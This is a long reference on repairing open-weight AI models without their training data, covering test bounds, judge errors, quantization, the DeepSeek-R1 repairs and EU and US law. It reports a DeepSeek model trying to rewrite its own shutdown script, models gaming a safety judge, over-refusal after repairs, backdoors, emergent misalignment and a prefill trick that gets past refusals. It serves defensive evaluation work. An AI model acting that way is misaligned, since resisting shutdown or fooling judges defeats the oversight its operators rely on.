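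None of the methods fixed the failures cleanly. AST made the models refuse more of the harmful prompts than any other method did, but it also made them refuse almost half of the harmless ones. AlphaSteer did the least damage on average but left a fifth of the harmful prompts unrefused. A repairer would probably get worse results with an unfamiliar failure, because Canesse and colleagues chose the settings using separate prompts of the same kinds, including harmless ones.

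A repairer has to measure both general ability and refusals of harmless prompts, because the first was a poor guide to the second. On Llama, CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points but raised refusals of harmless prompts by 26 points. On Mistral, AlphaSteer lowered the MMLU score by 10.3 points but raised these refusals by only 3.4 points.

The methods also ranked differently on different models. On Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, AST was among the methods that refused least often. It refused 5.5% of harmless prompts and missed 37.5% of harmful ones, while AlphaSteer refused 25.2% of harmless prompts and missed 20.3% of harmful ones.

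### The rule of three

Suppose a repaired model fails on an unknown share $p$ of prompts. The chance that $n$ independent tests all come back clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%, since a model with a higher rate would pass all the tests less than one time in 20. Solving for $p$ gives

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

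Running 3,000 tests without a failure bounds a model's failure rate at about 0.1%. A service that handles ten million calls a week could still have up to 10,000 failures a week at that rate. The file upload that Cohere saw in Alibaba's model was so rare that 3,000 tests would have missed it at least 97% of the time. Bounding the failure rate at one in 100,000 takes 300,000 tests without a failure.

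The tests also have to be independent, which they aren't if they use variants of the same prompt. If a repairer tests 100 failures with 30 similar prompts each, and all 30 tend to pass or fail together, the 3,000 tests provide about as much information as 100 independent ones, so the bound is 3%.

The rule is of little use for detecting backdoors. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $(10^5)^3=10^{15}$ strings of three tokens. If one of them is the trigger, the probability that 3,000 random strings include it is about three in a trillion. Trying them all at 1,000 per second would take more than 30,000 years. The 0.1% bound is still correct, because the model behaves well on nearly all random strings. But an attacker will enter the trigger deliberately, and the backdoor may work every time they do.

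A repairer is more likely to find a backdoor's trigger if a single token from it is sometimes enough to activate the backdoor, as in one of the models Microsoft tested, because it is feasible to try every token in the vocabulary. Microsoft's scanner can narrow the search further.

### When users' prompts differ from the test prompts

The bound on the failure rate applies only to prompts like those in the test. Suppose a model never fails on questions in English but fails on 20% of questions in another language. An English test will find no failures however long it runs. If 5% of users' questions are in the other language, the model will fail on 1% of all questions.

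In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) edited a small set of neurons in Llama 3.2 1B so that harmful requests in other languages would produce activations more like those for English. The edited model gave no unsafe answers to 313 harmful requests in English, which bounds the failure rate at about 1%. It gave 144 unsafe answers (46%) to the same requests in Bengali, down from 179 before the edit. In Hebrew, the number rose from 109 to 115. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama also got slightly worse in Hebrew, while all five Qwen models improved. PatchBench would not reveal the gap between English and Bengali or Hebrew, because its only translations are into French and Spanish.

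Sometimes a repaired model misbehaves more often on prompts that resemble the missing training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. Models trained this way also start to lie and give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. The researchers then tried to repair the model with 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on the standard test questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, at 0.41%.

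That rate is still low, so the repair mostly worked. The hidden fault was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the flawed code with harmless conversations in a single training run. With 20% flawed code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was poisonous fish recipes. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

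Anyone who had seen the recipes in the training data would think to ask the model about fish, but a repairer without the data has no particular reason to. A long test on general questions would not make up for leaving out the questions about fish.

### How judges miscount

The rule of three also holds only if the tester notices every failure. If a judge catches a random share $s$ of them, the bound rises to $3/(sn)$. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared a judge model with human labels on answers from Qwen2.5 3B that had been forced to begin with a few compliant words. The judge marked 21.1% of the answers as harmful, compared with 38.3% in the human labels. Allowing for its false alarms, the judge caught roughly half of the harmful answers, which would double the bound for 3,000 clean tests from 0.1% to 0.2%. Many of the disputed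 answers had started to comply when they reached the length limit, so allowing longer answers might narrow the gap.

Keyword matching, the simplest way to count refusals, searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checked a standard list of 31 phrases against human labels on 200 answers from 32 models. The list was right 77.5% of the time and missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models had refused in words that weren't on the list. GPT-4o, used as a judge, was right 94% of the time.

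Missed refusals make a repair look worse than it is, but detectors also commonly mistake other answers for refusals, which can make a repair appear to have taught a model to refuse when it has not. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) combined keyword matching with a small judge model, which labeled 218,901 answers as refusals. A later check, which human reviewers had confirmed to be fairly accurate, found that 36.5% of these were probably not refusals.

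Fang and colleagues used WildGuard both to correct GR-SAP's training data and to score the result, so harmful answers that WildGuard misses could go undetected at both steps. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) found that Jev, a commercial safety judge, confidently passed 30 of 267 answers that humans had labeled harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30, and WildGuard missed 16. If Llama Guard's errors were independent of Jev's, it would have missed only about three. A second classifier is therefore a useful check, but it may overlook about half of what the first one missed.

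Training against a judge can push a model toward the judge's mistakes. Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the judge Jev rated an answer to a harmful prompt as more likely safe than harmful. The success rate of attacks from the public benchmark HarmBench fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%. But the share of answers that Jev confidently passed and a separate classifier labeled harmful rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. When the reward was Jev's estimated probability that the answer was safe, such answers became rarer in all 11 runs.

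The separate classifier seems to have overestimated the problem. In an audit of two of the runs with the probability reward, two annotators judged only 13.3% of the disputed answers to be harmful, and they often disagreed. They settled on ten of the confidently passed answers as harmful, and two much stronger language models caught only one of these. Human review of a sample is hard to replace here, even though the annotators were uncertain too.

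The choice of judge can also change how large a problem appears. *REFLECTOR* (2026) scored the same saved answers to indirect jailbreaks with four judges, and the share rated safe ranged from 94.6% to 99.2%. The strictest judge therefore found more than six times as many unsafe answers as the most lenient. Judges may disagree more about long conversations. In *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, two judges agreed on 98.3% of answers to single requests but on only 62.1% of answers in conversations with several turns.

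Reporting only how well a repaired model resists attacks can make the repair look better than it is, because the model may also have started refusing harmless requests. In one of the runs by Lee and colleagues, the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5 7B fell from 24% to 4.7%. The same model refused 76.9% of the harmless but suspicious-sounding requests in another test set, up from 17.9%.

Some judges mistake harmless answers for successful attacks. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that its judge for successful attacks was detecting any answer that wasn't a refusal. The judge reported an attack on 61% to 70% of harmless prompts, where no attack was possible. By that measure, every harmless request that a repaired model wrongly refuses counts as an improvement. Running the judge on harmless prompts first is an easy way to catch this.

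### Whether a repair lasts

Many companies fine-tune a model for their own task or compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and either change may undo even a well-tested repair.

*DurableUn* (2026) tested several unlearning methods by briefly fine-tuning the repaired models on unrelated public data. For three methods, the score on the forgotten material rose from below 4% to between 11% and 44%. For a fourth, designed to withstand later changes, it fell from 4% to zero. *SPQR* (2025) reports that harmful behavior also returned in image generators after ordinary fine-tuning. Picture quality stayed the same or improved, so a company that checked only the kinds of pictures it wanted would not notice the harmful behavior.

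The effect of fine-tuning on safety is hard to predict. Han and Takahashi tested seven public models that other people had fine-tuned from the aligned Llama 3.2 1B or its relatives. The models' scores for resisting harmful requests ranged from 14.2 points below the aligned model's score to 6.2 points above it. The models' descriptions did not reliably indicate which had become less safe, so each model needs its own test.

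Compression usually means quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six models. In ten of them, refusal of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points while the measured quality of the text stayed about the same or improved. Seven of those ten were among the study's 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods.

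Kaya found that 4-bit copies can also become more cautious. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45% of a set of jailbreak prompts, and its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B became less cautious, continuing harmful answers more often than the original when given the opening words. Both studies found little change with Q4_K_M, another common 4-bit format, so the number of bits alone does not determine the effect.

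Kaya's method is also useful for comparing a model before and after a repair. The judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts even for 8-bit copies, which are nearly identical to the originals, and about as many verdicts improved as worsened. A few new failures after a repair therefore don't prove damage. The test is whether changes in one direction clearly outnumber changes in the other. For the 4-bit Llama, 54 prompts went from compliance to noncompliance and 13 went the other way, a split that chance would produce less than once in a million tries.

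These quantization results concern the models' original safety training. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains why quantization can undo a repair made by unlearning. If the nearest quantization levels are 0.010 and 0.011, an original weight of 0.01020 and a repaired weight of 0.01021 both round to 0.010, so the repair to that weight is lost. In the methods tested, the typical change to a weight was 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between levels. This explanation does not cover every weight, because some lie so close to a rounding boundary that a tiny change pushes them across it, and they then move by a full step. This may be why the forgotten knowledge came back only in part, raising test scores by a few percentage points.

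Their own method changes about 3% of the weights and enlarges any change too small to survive rounding. After quantization, the model's score on the forgotten material fell by another four points instead of recovering. But a lower score may only mean that compression made the model worse at everything. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) therefore measures general ability alongside forgetting. It found that removing specific texts was much less stable under quantization than removing hazardous knowledge.

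## Deployers and acquirers: cases, choices and legal duties

The best-documented repairs by outside companies concern DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its thinking before it answers. Anyone can download its weights, but DeepSeek has not published the training data.

R1 had two widely reported faults. It refused questions on topics that the Chinese government censors, or answered them with official positions. It also gave unsafe answers more often than some rivals. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues judged 12% of the answers from a smaller version of R1 unsafe, compared with 1.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek itself, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, and as superior only when combined with a separate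 risk control system.

### Two repairs of DeepSeek-R1

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, set out to remove only the censorship. Its experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors, according to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*. Perplexity then trained a classifier to recognize these topics in several languages and used it to search user prompts. The company kept 40,000 prompts, all from users who had agreed to training on their questions, and filtered out any with personal information.

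The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity described finding good answers to the prompts as one of its biggest challenges and has not disclosed its exact sources.

Perplexity released the repaired model, R1 1776, in February 2025. The model's Hugging Face page, *R1 1776*, describes a test with more than 1,000 examples in which human annotators and judge models looked for evasive or sanitized answers. Perplexity called the model fully uncensored and reported that it performed on par with the original in mathematics and reasoning.

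Microsoft's version, MAI-DS-R1, followed in April 2025 and addressed both faults. Microsoft used 110,000 safety examples from the public data behind Tulu 3, an open language model, and about 350,000 examples of its own on topics with reported biases. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, R1 itself generated the reasoning and final answers for both sets.

This is close to the way GR-SAP repairs a model with its own answers, and it works only if R1 can give better answers than it normally does. Microsoft doesn't explain how it got R1 to answer questions it usually refused. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) demonstrate one way in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. When they started the model's reasoning with the words "I know that", it described the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, a subject it otherwise refused to discuss. The knowledge was still in the weights, so a repairer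 didn't have to supply it.

Microsoft compared the original R1 with both repaired versions. The blocked questions in the table are 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics that R1 avoids. The harmful requests are 320 prompts from the HarmBench benchmark. For these, Microsoft scored the reasoning separately from the final answer because the reasoning can contain dangerous details even when the answer doesn't.

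| Measure | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked questions answered (%) | 30.7 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| How well the answers fit the question (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful-response rate, final answers (%) | 44.1 | 48.1 | 20.9 |
| Harmful-response rate, reasoning (%) | 39.4 | 32.5 | 13.4 |
| School mathematics in English (%) | 97.2 | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| School mathematics in Chinese (%) | 88.0 | 79.6 | 90.0 |

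Both repairs removed nearly all refusals of the blocked questions, but R1 1776's answers fit the questions less well. Its final answers were also slightly less safe than the original's, by about 13 of the 320 prompts, which could be due to chance.

MAI-DS-R1 halved the harmful-response rate but still gave harmful answers to about one request in five. The rate fell from 35.7% to 14.3% for requests about chemical and biological threats, but only from 51.9% to 38.5% for cybercrime.

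In these tests, Perplexity's statement that reasoning survived the repair holds for English, but R1 1776 lost more than eight points on mathematics questions in Chinese. Judging by their description, none of the 40,000 prompts involved arithmetic. A repairer who changes how a model handles political questions in one language should also test unrelated skills in that language.

Microsoft was testing its own model against a competitor's, and it did not report testing whether MAI-DS-R1 refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. There is some reason to expect new refusals, because a company that trains a model on a public safety dataset also adopts its creators' view of what to refuse. According to Rager and colleagues, Tulu 3's safety data also teaches a model to turn down incomplete requests and questions about its personal preferences.

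### What outside tests found

Rager and colleagues built a crawler to find refusals that nobody had thought to test for. The crawler writes the opening words of the model's reasoning or answer so that the model continues with a list of forbidden topics. The model then writes six requests about each new topic, and the crawler records the topic as refused if the model refuses at least half of them. The crawler uses each refused topic to start another list.

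The crawler was first tested on Tulu 3, whose safety data is public, and found 83% of the 36 topics that the model had learned to refuse. Simply asking the model for its forbidden topics found 77%, but with R1 this approach missed the political ones.

With its weights stored in 8 bits, a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, including human rights and the COVID-19 pandemic, but it refused none of them at full precision. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the 8-bit version skipped its reasoning and apologized, as the unrepaired model tends to do when it refuses.

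A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's online service had been running the quantized version, although Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision one. The company had fixed this by April 8, 2025. Its original test may have been accurate for the full-precision version, but it didn't cover the version paying customers were using.

Rager and colleagues did not establish why quantization brought the censorship back. Rounding may have erased the small weight changes that had removed it, as happens with some unlearning methods, though 8-bit versions usually behave much like the originals.

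The repair also seems to have worked less well in Chinese. A developer known as xlr8harder gave several models 50 requests critical of the Chinese government, such as one for an essay on censorship under China's Great Firewall. R1 1776 refused many of them in Chinese, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. The developer suspected that the repair had failed to generalize, because political text in Chinese is more heavily censored.

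This is hard to reconcile with the 99.1% that Microsoft measured across 11 languages. The gap may be partly because xlr8harder used different requests and translated them with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without being able to check the translations. The test also took place a few weeks after R1 1776 came out, so if xlr8harder used Perplexity's own service, the quantized version could explain some of the refusals.

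Gaps between languages also occur in models that aren't Chinese and haven't been repaired. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also answered fewer of the requests in Chinese. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that researchers found more Beijing-friendly answers from GPT-4o and Claude Opus in Chinese than in English. Testing in a third language could help a repairer tell whether a problem is related to Chinese text or to a general weakness outside English. SpeechMap.ai tested DeepSeek's later R1-0528 this way, with 50 sensitive questions in English, Chinese and Finnish (China Media Project, 2025). If a model answers freely in Finnish but not in Chinese, the problem is probably related to Chinese text.

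R1-0528 also shows how quickly a repair becomes outdated. It replaced the model that Perplexity and Microsoft had repaired, and neither company's repaired weights fix the new model. A single release can include several models to repair. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) describes safety-tuned versions of R1 and of the six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from it.

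### Similar repairs in 2026

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes work that two companies published in October 2026 on Alibaba's Qwen models. Interpretic AI measured how often Qwen3.8-27B censored its answers to political questions in Chinese, then released a version without the censorship. Hirundo found that the security of code written by Qwen3-Coder varied with the client named in the system prompt, and also released a modified model.

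The behavior Hirundo found resembles a backdoor triggered by the client's name, but the finding doesn't show that anyone planted it. The model could have learned it from patterns in ordinary text. Rager and colleagues mention the same uncertainty about refusals. Telling deliberate training from accidental generalization requires the training data.

No independent group had replicated either company's measurements by November 1, 2026. Both companies publish modified models, so they benefit both from finding a fault and from reporting that they fixed it. A company considering one of these versions should run its own tests on the exact files it plans to deploy, in the languages its customers use.

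### A developer that controls the data

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, could change the training itself. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro is a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, according to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. As that training continued, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the skill to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

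For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model's ability to write attacks for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts per task. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security material and 33.3% for Kimi K3, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

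Without the cuts, the score would have risen 57.2 points over K3. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. General programming practice probably teaches much of the same skill, and removing that practice would have made the model worse at programming.

Moonshot's stated aim was also modest. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as wanting to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the global frontier of cyber capabilities. By Moonshot's own figures, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored higher, at 85.7%.

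Unlike the companies that repaired R1, Moonshot had the training data, so it could trace the behavior to its sources and train a comparison model to measure the effect of removing them. But the effect was small, which shows that access to training data doesn't guarantee a thorough repair. Moonshot also can't prevent people who download the model from fine-tuning it on public descriptions of security flaws.

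### Buying a model without its patient records

Suppose a European hospital group wants to buy a model for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The seller, a small company, trained the model on 400,000 images from five other hospitals. Its contracts with those hospitals forbid sharing the images.

The group tests the model on 500 of its own patients with collapsed lungs, and the model detects 81% of the cases. It detects 282 of the 300 (94%) in patients who already have a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert as treatment, but only 122 of the 200 (61%) in patients without one. The model has probably learned to recognize the tube, because most of the collapsed lungs in its training data had already received treatment. The overall score doesn't show that the model does worst on undiagnosed patients, who need it most.

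With the training data, the repair could be simple. Suppose the seller's images include 20,000 collapsed lungs, 18,000 of them with a drain. The seller could mark which images show a drain and then multiply the loss on the other 2,000 by nine, so that both kinds count equally:

$$18{,}000\times1=2{,}000\times9$$

The hospital group can't do this with the weights alone. It has 200 suitable images and needs some of them for testing. If it trains on 120 and the repaired model then finds all of the other 80, by the rule of three, its miss rate could still be almost 4%. The group also couldn't check whether the repair had damaged the model's performance on the other five hospitals' X-ray machines.

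The group should therefore negotiate for more than the weights before it signs, because the seller may plan to delete the images after the sale. The most useful thing to negotiate for is a repair run on the seller's premises. The group sends its training code, and the seller runs it on the original images and returns only the new weights. The repaired model can still leak information about the patients, as measured in the section on privacy, but the group never handles their records.

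The seller can also share test results without sharing the images. If it set aside some images from training, it can run the group's test script on them and return a table of scores, split by hospital, machine and whether a drain is present. The group would learn more from these scores than from the single accuracy figure in a sales brochure. It should ask how many patients each score is based on, since a perfect result on ten patients means little.

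The seller can hand over earlier checkpoints with almost no effort. If the seller added the images from a large surgical department late in training, a checkpoint from before then may rely less on drains, and the group could use it as a reference model or merge its weights with the final ones. The seller could also run the training images through the model once and save each layer's average activations, which would help anyone who later tries to reconstruct substitute images. Averages over 400,000 images are unlikely to expose a patient, but averages over a rare disease with six patients might.

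The contract should state how long the seller will keep the images and what each later repair run will cost. If the seller goes bankrupt, one of the five hospitals might be willing to hold the images and run repairs. The hospitals' original agreements may cover only the first training run, so the group also needs their written permission for repairs. It should also ask whether any patient has requested deletion and whether any authority is investigating how the seller collected the data.

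### Whether to repair, filter, restrict or replace

Repairing a model makes sense if the repairer can describe the fault, has examples of it, and can test the result. The X-ray model meets these conditions, although the group has few examples. The medical chatbot from the first section meets them more easily, because the company can write as many harmful test requests as it likes.

An outside filter is better for a fault that is rare or hard to reproduce but easy to recognize. Cohere's sandbox blocked the Qwen upload even though no one knew what had caused the upload. Filters also help when a repair only partly works. Microsoft recommends them for MAI-DS-R1 and applies one by default when customers run the model on its Azure cloud service.

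Companies that download a model's weights don't get the provider's filters, so they have to provide their own. In a test by the safety organization Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a policy requiring separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights, so one approval no longer implies the other.

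Restricting the model's use works if the deployer can keep the problem cases away from it. Until a repair is ready, the hospital group could let the model move suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue but hide its "no collapsed lung" results, so that a radiologist reads every image without false reassurance. This keeps most of the benefit for the 61% of untreated cases that the model finds. The restriction can fail if busy staff treat X-rays at the back of the queue as safe.

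Replacement is the safest choice when the deployer distrusts the model's origin and can't say what the fault might be, as with a suspected backdoor. It is also often the cheapest. A company that ran R1 in early 2025 could have switched to a much stronger open model by late 2026. But it would have had to test the new model from the beginning, and most open-weight models also come without training data. Models released with their training data, such as OLMo 2, are worth considering if the use is sensitive and a somewhat weaker model is good enough.

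### When a repairer becomes a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market. A provider has to document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations.

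A company that modifies someone else's model may become a provider. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold for the computation used in the modification at one third of that used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the threshold is one third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of $10^{23}$ for any other general-purpose model. A modifier that exceeds the threshold has a provider's duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data.

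A rough estimate for MAI-DS-R1 shows how far most repairs are from this line. Training takes about six operations per active parameter and token. R1's base model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about $3.3\times10^{24}$ operations, so the line is at about $1.1\times10^{24}$. Microsoft used 460,000 examples. If they averaged 2,000 tokens each, the repair took about

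$$6\times(37\times10^{9})\times(460{,}000\times2{,}000)\approx2\times10^{20}$$

operations. Having R1 write the answers would add about a third. The total is roughly 0.025% of the amount that would make Microsoft a provider of the modified model.

The weight edits and learned prefixes described earlier use far less than that. The main exception is distillation into a student with fresh or heavily damaged weights, which can take more than half as much computation as training a new model. A company that removes a dangerous ability as thoroughly as current methods allow might therefore become a provider, while someone who deletes a model's refusal direction in a few minutes doesn't. Computation is easy to measure, but it is a poor indicator of how much a change affects safety.

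The guidelines give the Commission's interpretation, which courts don't have to follow. Under that interpretation, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU from a model's release, a company that downloads the weights, builds the model into a product and sells the product in the EU counts as the model's provider, even if it doesn't change the model.

The compute threshold doesn't apply to the hospital group's X-ray classifier, because it is not a general-purpose model. The Act, as adopted in 2024, has different rules for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Anyone who substantially modifies such a system, or puts their own name on it, takes over the provider's duties. A change is substantial if the original safety assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or the intended purpose. Retraining the model to find untreated collapsed lungs might well count as substantial.

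In return, the Act requires the original provider to give the new one necessary information and reasonable technical access. This duty could support the group's request for test results or a repair run, but it doesn't entitle the group to patient records. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk products until as late as August 2028, so a buyer should put these rights in the contract instead of relying on the Act.

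### What the public training-data summary offers

The summary that providers must publish follows a Commission template and covers all stages of training, including alignment. Providers name the large public datasets they used, list the websites they took the most content from (the top 10%, for large companies), and state whether they used licensed data, user data or text written by other AI models.

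The summary can help a repairer choose public substitutes for the missing data and decide which languages and subjects to test. If another model wrote some of the training text, the repairer can look for that model's known faults. But the summary contains no examples, labels or triggers. In the earlier experiment, a summary that listed cooking websites would not have revealed that the model had learned from poisonous fish recipes.

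Microsoft's (2025) data summary for MAI-DS-R1 has much the same headings as the Commission's template, and it shows how little such a document can contain. Microsoft describes the 350,000 internal examples only as multilingual and about "topics with reported biases". It confirms that it used AI-generated data but does not name R1 as the model that generated it. On personal data, it says only that it follows the law. Every example was text, but Microsoft states in one entry that the training data included no text and lists the examples under "other" data instead. The summary would be almost no help to someone trying to find out why MAI-DS-R1 gave a strange answer about Taiwan.

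### Personal data inside a model

Data protection law can apply to the weights themselves. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it directly, or obtain such data through queries, by any means people are reasonably likely to use.

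Many of the repair methods in this reference are means of that kind. If a contractor can sample a patient's note from a hospital's chatbot to build repair data, the hospital will struggle to argue that the chatbot is anonymous. Measurements of leakage from distilled students suggest that distillation alone doesn't guarantee anonymity. A repairer should assume that the law covers both the weights and the generated data until someone has tested them.

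The Board also considered cases where one company deploys a model that another trained unlawfully. Even though the deployer didn't train the model, it should assess whether the developer broke the law, by looking at where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. The assessment should be more thorough if the model poses greater risks to the people in the data. If the model is anonymous by the time the deployer uses it, the earlier violation should not affect that use.

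The hospital group can't examine the records itself, so it needs to obtain and keep the seller's agreements with the five hospitals, the results of any extraction tests, and a promise to report later complaints. Regulators can order a company to erase unlawfully used data and, if lesser measures are not enough, the model. The hospital group would then lose the model even if it had fixed the unsafe behavior.

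A later judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, from September 2025, may help some buyers. It held that data with names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people. A buyer could try a similar argument about a model's weights. That argument would be weaker for a chatbot that can reproduce a name and date of admission than for a classifier that only answers "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung".

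### US orders to delete data or models

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021, it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models built with its users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms developed with data it had collected illegally from children. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete its face recognition images and any models built from them, and tell third parties to do the same.

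These orders cover models derived even partly from the data. They would cover a repaired copy, and probably a student distilled from the model, because the student's abilities come from the same data. Rite Aid's duty to notify third parties shows that a deletion order can reach companies that had no part in the violation. An acquirer can partly protect itself by requiring the seller to pay for a replacement if an order forces the acquirer to delete the model.

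Copyright disputes have so far not led to the deletion of models. When Anthropic settled with authors in 2025, it agreed to destroy the pirated books but not the models. Orders to delete models may become rarer, since the US government told the FTC in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The law also covers companies that substantially modify a model, including by fine-tuning, so a company that releases a repaired model to Californians may have to describe the data it used for the repair, even if it knows nothing about the original data.

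### Who should have the duty to repair

One reason to place the duty on downstream companies is that nobody else may be able or willing to act. A developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and it may have no interest in fixing an old model or in removing a behavior that its own government requires. The company that deploys the model knows who uses it and for what, earns money from that use, and can make some of the repairs described earlier in minutes.

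The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. A company that sells a product containing a defective open model can be liable for the resulting harm, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as its manufacturer.

The main objection to a duty to repair is that downstream companies often lack the ability to do it. Perplexity employed experts, built its own classifier and ran more than 1,000 tests, and its customers still received a censored model for weeks. A clinic with two programmers would do worse. If thousands of companies each repair the same download, most will repeat work that a developer with the training data could do once, and some will make their copy less safe, as happened to models fine-tuned on BeaverTails.

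A duty to repair could also discourage testing. A company that finds a fault would have to fix it or stop using the model, while one that never tested could plead ignorance. Downstream companies also don't always agree on what a fault is. Perplexity regarded R1's political refusals as censorship to remove, but a company operating in China has to keep them. A law requiring repair would have to define the faults, which is much easier for instructions for building a weapon than for an answer about Taiwan.

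The strength of these objections depends on what the duty demands. It is reasonable to expect every deployer to test the exact model it runs, in the languages and for the uses it is deployed for, and to filter, restrict or withdraw the model if it fails. None of that requires the training data. It is much less reasonable to expect a deployer to prove that a fault is gone from the weights, since even specialists can't do that for a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

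Developers could reduce the burden considerably by publishing earlier checkpoints, accepting fault reports, and running tests or repairs on their own data when a deployer finds a serious problem. A duty to do this would be hard to enforce against a developer abroad, and it would sometimes conflict with privacy law, which limits how long a company may keep personal data. For patient records, the seller and the buyer would need to agree on a fixed repair period, after which the seller deletes the data.
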